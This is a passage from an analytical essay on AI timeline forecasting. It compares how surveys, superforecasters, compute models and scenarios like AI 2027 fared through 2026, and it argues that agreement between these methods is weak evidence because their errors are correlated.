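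Todd scored forecasts over roughly the 18 months to October 2026. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most and that AI experts also underestimated it, while company leaders were a little too optimistic. Events that these leaders expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months. *AI 2027* was among the most accurate forecasts, with events moving 70–90% as fast as it described, according to the AI Futures Project's own August assessment. By November, the project thought events were ahead of the scenario.

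Todd gives two reasons for underestimating progress on FrontierMath and similar tests. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and Todd had often assumed a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also hadn't fully appreciated that going from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can be as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. A compute modeller is less likely to make the second mistake, because compute models work in orders of magnitude. The first is a problem for any method that extrapolates, since someone has to choose which years of data to use.

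The same acceleration affected nearly every forecast in Todd's comparison. Superforecasters who underestimated mathematics, coding and revenue may have made a single mistake about the pace of AI that affected all three forecasts. The period therefore provides fewer independent tests than questions. Anyone who expected fast progress, for any reason, would look accurate over these 18 months.

The closest thing to a test of arrival dates comes from mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026, about 28 years earlier. Todd had given this only a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. This is a serious miss for surveys, but it doesn't count in favor of compute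 models, because none of them forecast it. AI can also be unusually strong in mathematics, where answers are easy to check, without being close to replacing most workers.

A broader question in the tournament was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, known for his work on advanced AI, would affirm that AGI exists by 2030. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and AI experts 9%.

Bond yields and share prices are harder to score because they don't provide explicit probabilities to check against outcomes. Forecasting platforms do provide them, and Sarma and colleagues note that Metaculus has been well calibrated on its resolved questions, meaning that events its users gave a 70% chance happened about 70% of the time. But they warn that this record, which comes mainly from specific, short-range questions, may not carry over to an unprecedented event decades away.

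### How forecasters combine the methods

With so little evidence about arrival dates, forecasters have to judge how much to trust each method. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* considers expert opinion, intuition, revenue, comparisons with the brain and benchmark trends. It bases its model on benchmark trends and treats the rest as reasons to adjust the result. The modellers' best guess is that extrapolating measured trends has a better record than intuition alone.

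In December 2025, Kokotajlo's intuition was that coding would be fully automated within five years. The model gave a somewhat later date than he felt was right, and he mostly went with the model. He didn't trust it very much, but he trusted no other single method more.

Lifland departed further from the same model. He moved his median date for the automation of coding only from late 2030 to mid-2032, but moved the date by which he was 90% confident from 2062 to 2085. He expected faster progress after that than the model did, and raised the chance of going from an Automated Coder to superintelligence within three years from 43% to 60%, partly because the model leaves out AI's help in designing and making chips.

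Lifland had also moved the previous model's forecast later, from December 2028 to 2030. That adjustment looked like good judgement when the group found mistakes in the model. But by November 2026 the group expected even the later milestone, a Superhuman AI Researcher, in 2027. If the group is right, both of Lifland's adjustments made the forecast worse. Forecasters who adjust a model by judgement can remove some of its errors, but they can also add the caution that made superforecasters underestimate AI.

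Sarma and colleagues recommend grouping forecasters by what they believe about the technology, rather than treating their forecasts as separate data points and averaging them. One group thinks present methods will reach AGI with more computing and modest improvements, another expects AGI to need new ideas, and a third accepts that AGI could come soon but expects the economy to change slowly. Sarma and colleagues suggest planning for each of these possibilities, as a defence ministry does for wars it considers unlikely.

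Averages of these forecasts need care because, when forecasters disagree about the basic picture, a single date is less stable than the probabilities for particular years. Suppose a forecaster gives 55% weight to a view on which AGI arrives before 2032 and 45% to a view on which it arrives after 2045. The combined median is before 2032. If a small change of opinion reverses the weights, the median moves by more than 13 years, to after 2045, while the probability of AGI by 2035 falls only from 55% to 45%.

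### Why agreement between methods is weak evidence

All three families have moved towards earlier dates. The Metaculus median for AGI went from about 2070 in 2020 to 2033 in early 2026, and the median in the main survey of AI researchers went from about 2060 in the 2022 wave to 2047 in the 2023 wave. Compute models with updated inputs now give dates around 2030 instead of the 2040s or 2050s. Sarma and colleagues argue that the consistency of this shift "across independent methods strengthens the signal".

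The methods aren't independent, though, and this greatly reduces what their agreement can show. Suppose three forecasts each have a typical error of ten years. If the correlation between any two errors is r, the typical error of their average is:

10 × √((1 + 2r) ÷ 3) years

If the errors are unrelated (r = 0), the average is off by about 5.8 years. If r = 0.8, it is off by 9.3 years, hardly better than a single forecast. Nobody has measured r for AI timelines, but there are several reasons to expect it to be high.

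Forecasters read the compute models, so their forecasts are not fully independent of them. In the 2022 tournament, one team explained that its higher forecasts for training costs came from members who followed Cotra's reasoning about company budgets and national projects. Hadshar then put the tournament's spending forecasts into Cotra's model, so those outside forecasts partly repeated Cotra's own reasoning. Traders who follow AI can read the same reports, and a market price that reflects those reports is not independent evidence for them.

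The models also rely partly on expert opinion. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts about the brain, and Cotra chose the weights on her anchors by judgement. The AI Futures Project used Anthropic's surveys of its own staff to estimate how much AI speeds up programmers. If AI researchers overestimate their tools, that error can affect both surveys of researchers and models that use their answers.

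Even the compute models are not fully independent of one another. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, Davidson's model and Epoch AI's GATE take their approach to the training requirement from Cotra's report. If all three give similar dates, that is partly because they share an assumption about the input with the least evidence behind it.

The same few organisations also produce much of the evidence. Epoch AI built two of the models, supplies much of the data for others and scored the AI Digest survey. It wrote up the survey's results with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, and the survey's questions largely followed the view of AI progress in *AI 2027*. Cotra and Kokotajlo both commented on the RAND review. None of this is improper in a small field, but an idea can spread through all three families before anyone outside has tested it.

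Investment also links the forecasts, because a company that expects AGI soon will spend more on chips. Higher spending raises the growth rate in a compute model, which then gives an earlier date and may encourage more investment. Sarma and colleagues describe this circularity, and point out that companies may also spend heavily only because they fear falling behind a rival. The extra chips may well bring AGI closer, but the spending doesn't independently confirm the forecast that encouraged it.

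Relying on someone else's model can still make a forecast more accurate. The tournament forecasters who followed Cotra on spending expected fast growth, and they came closer to what happened than those who started from current costs and expected little growth. But because they had relied on her model, their agreement with Cotra was not extra evidence that she was right.
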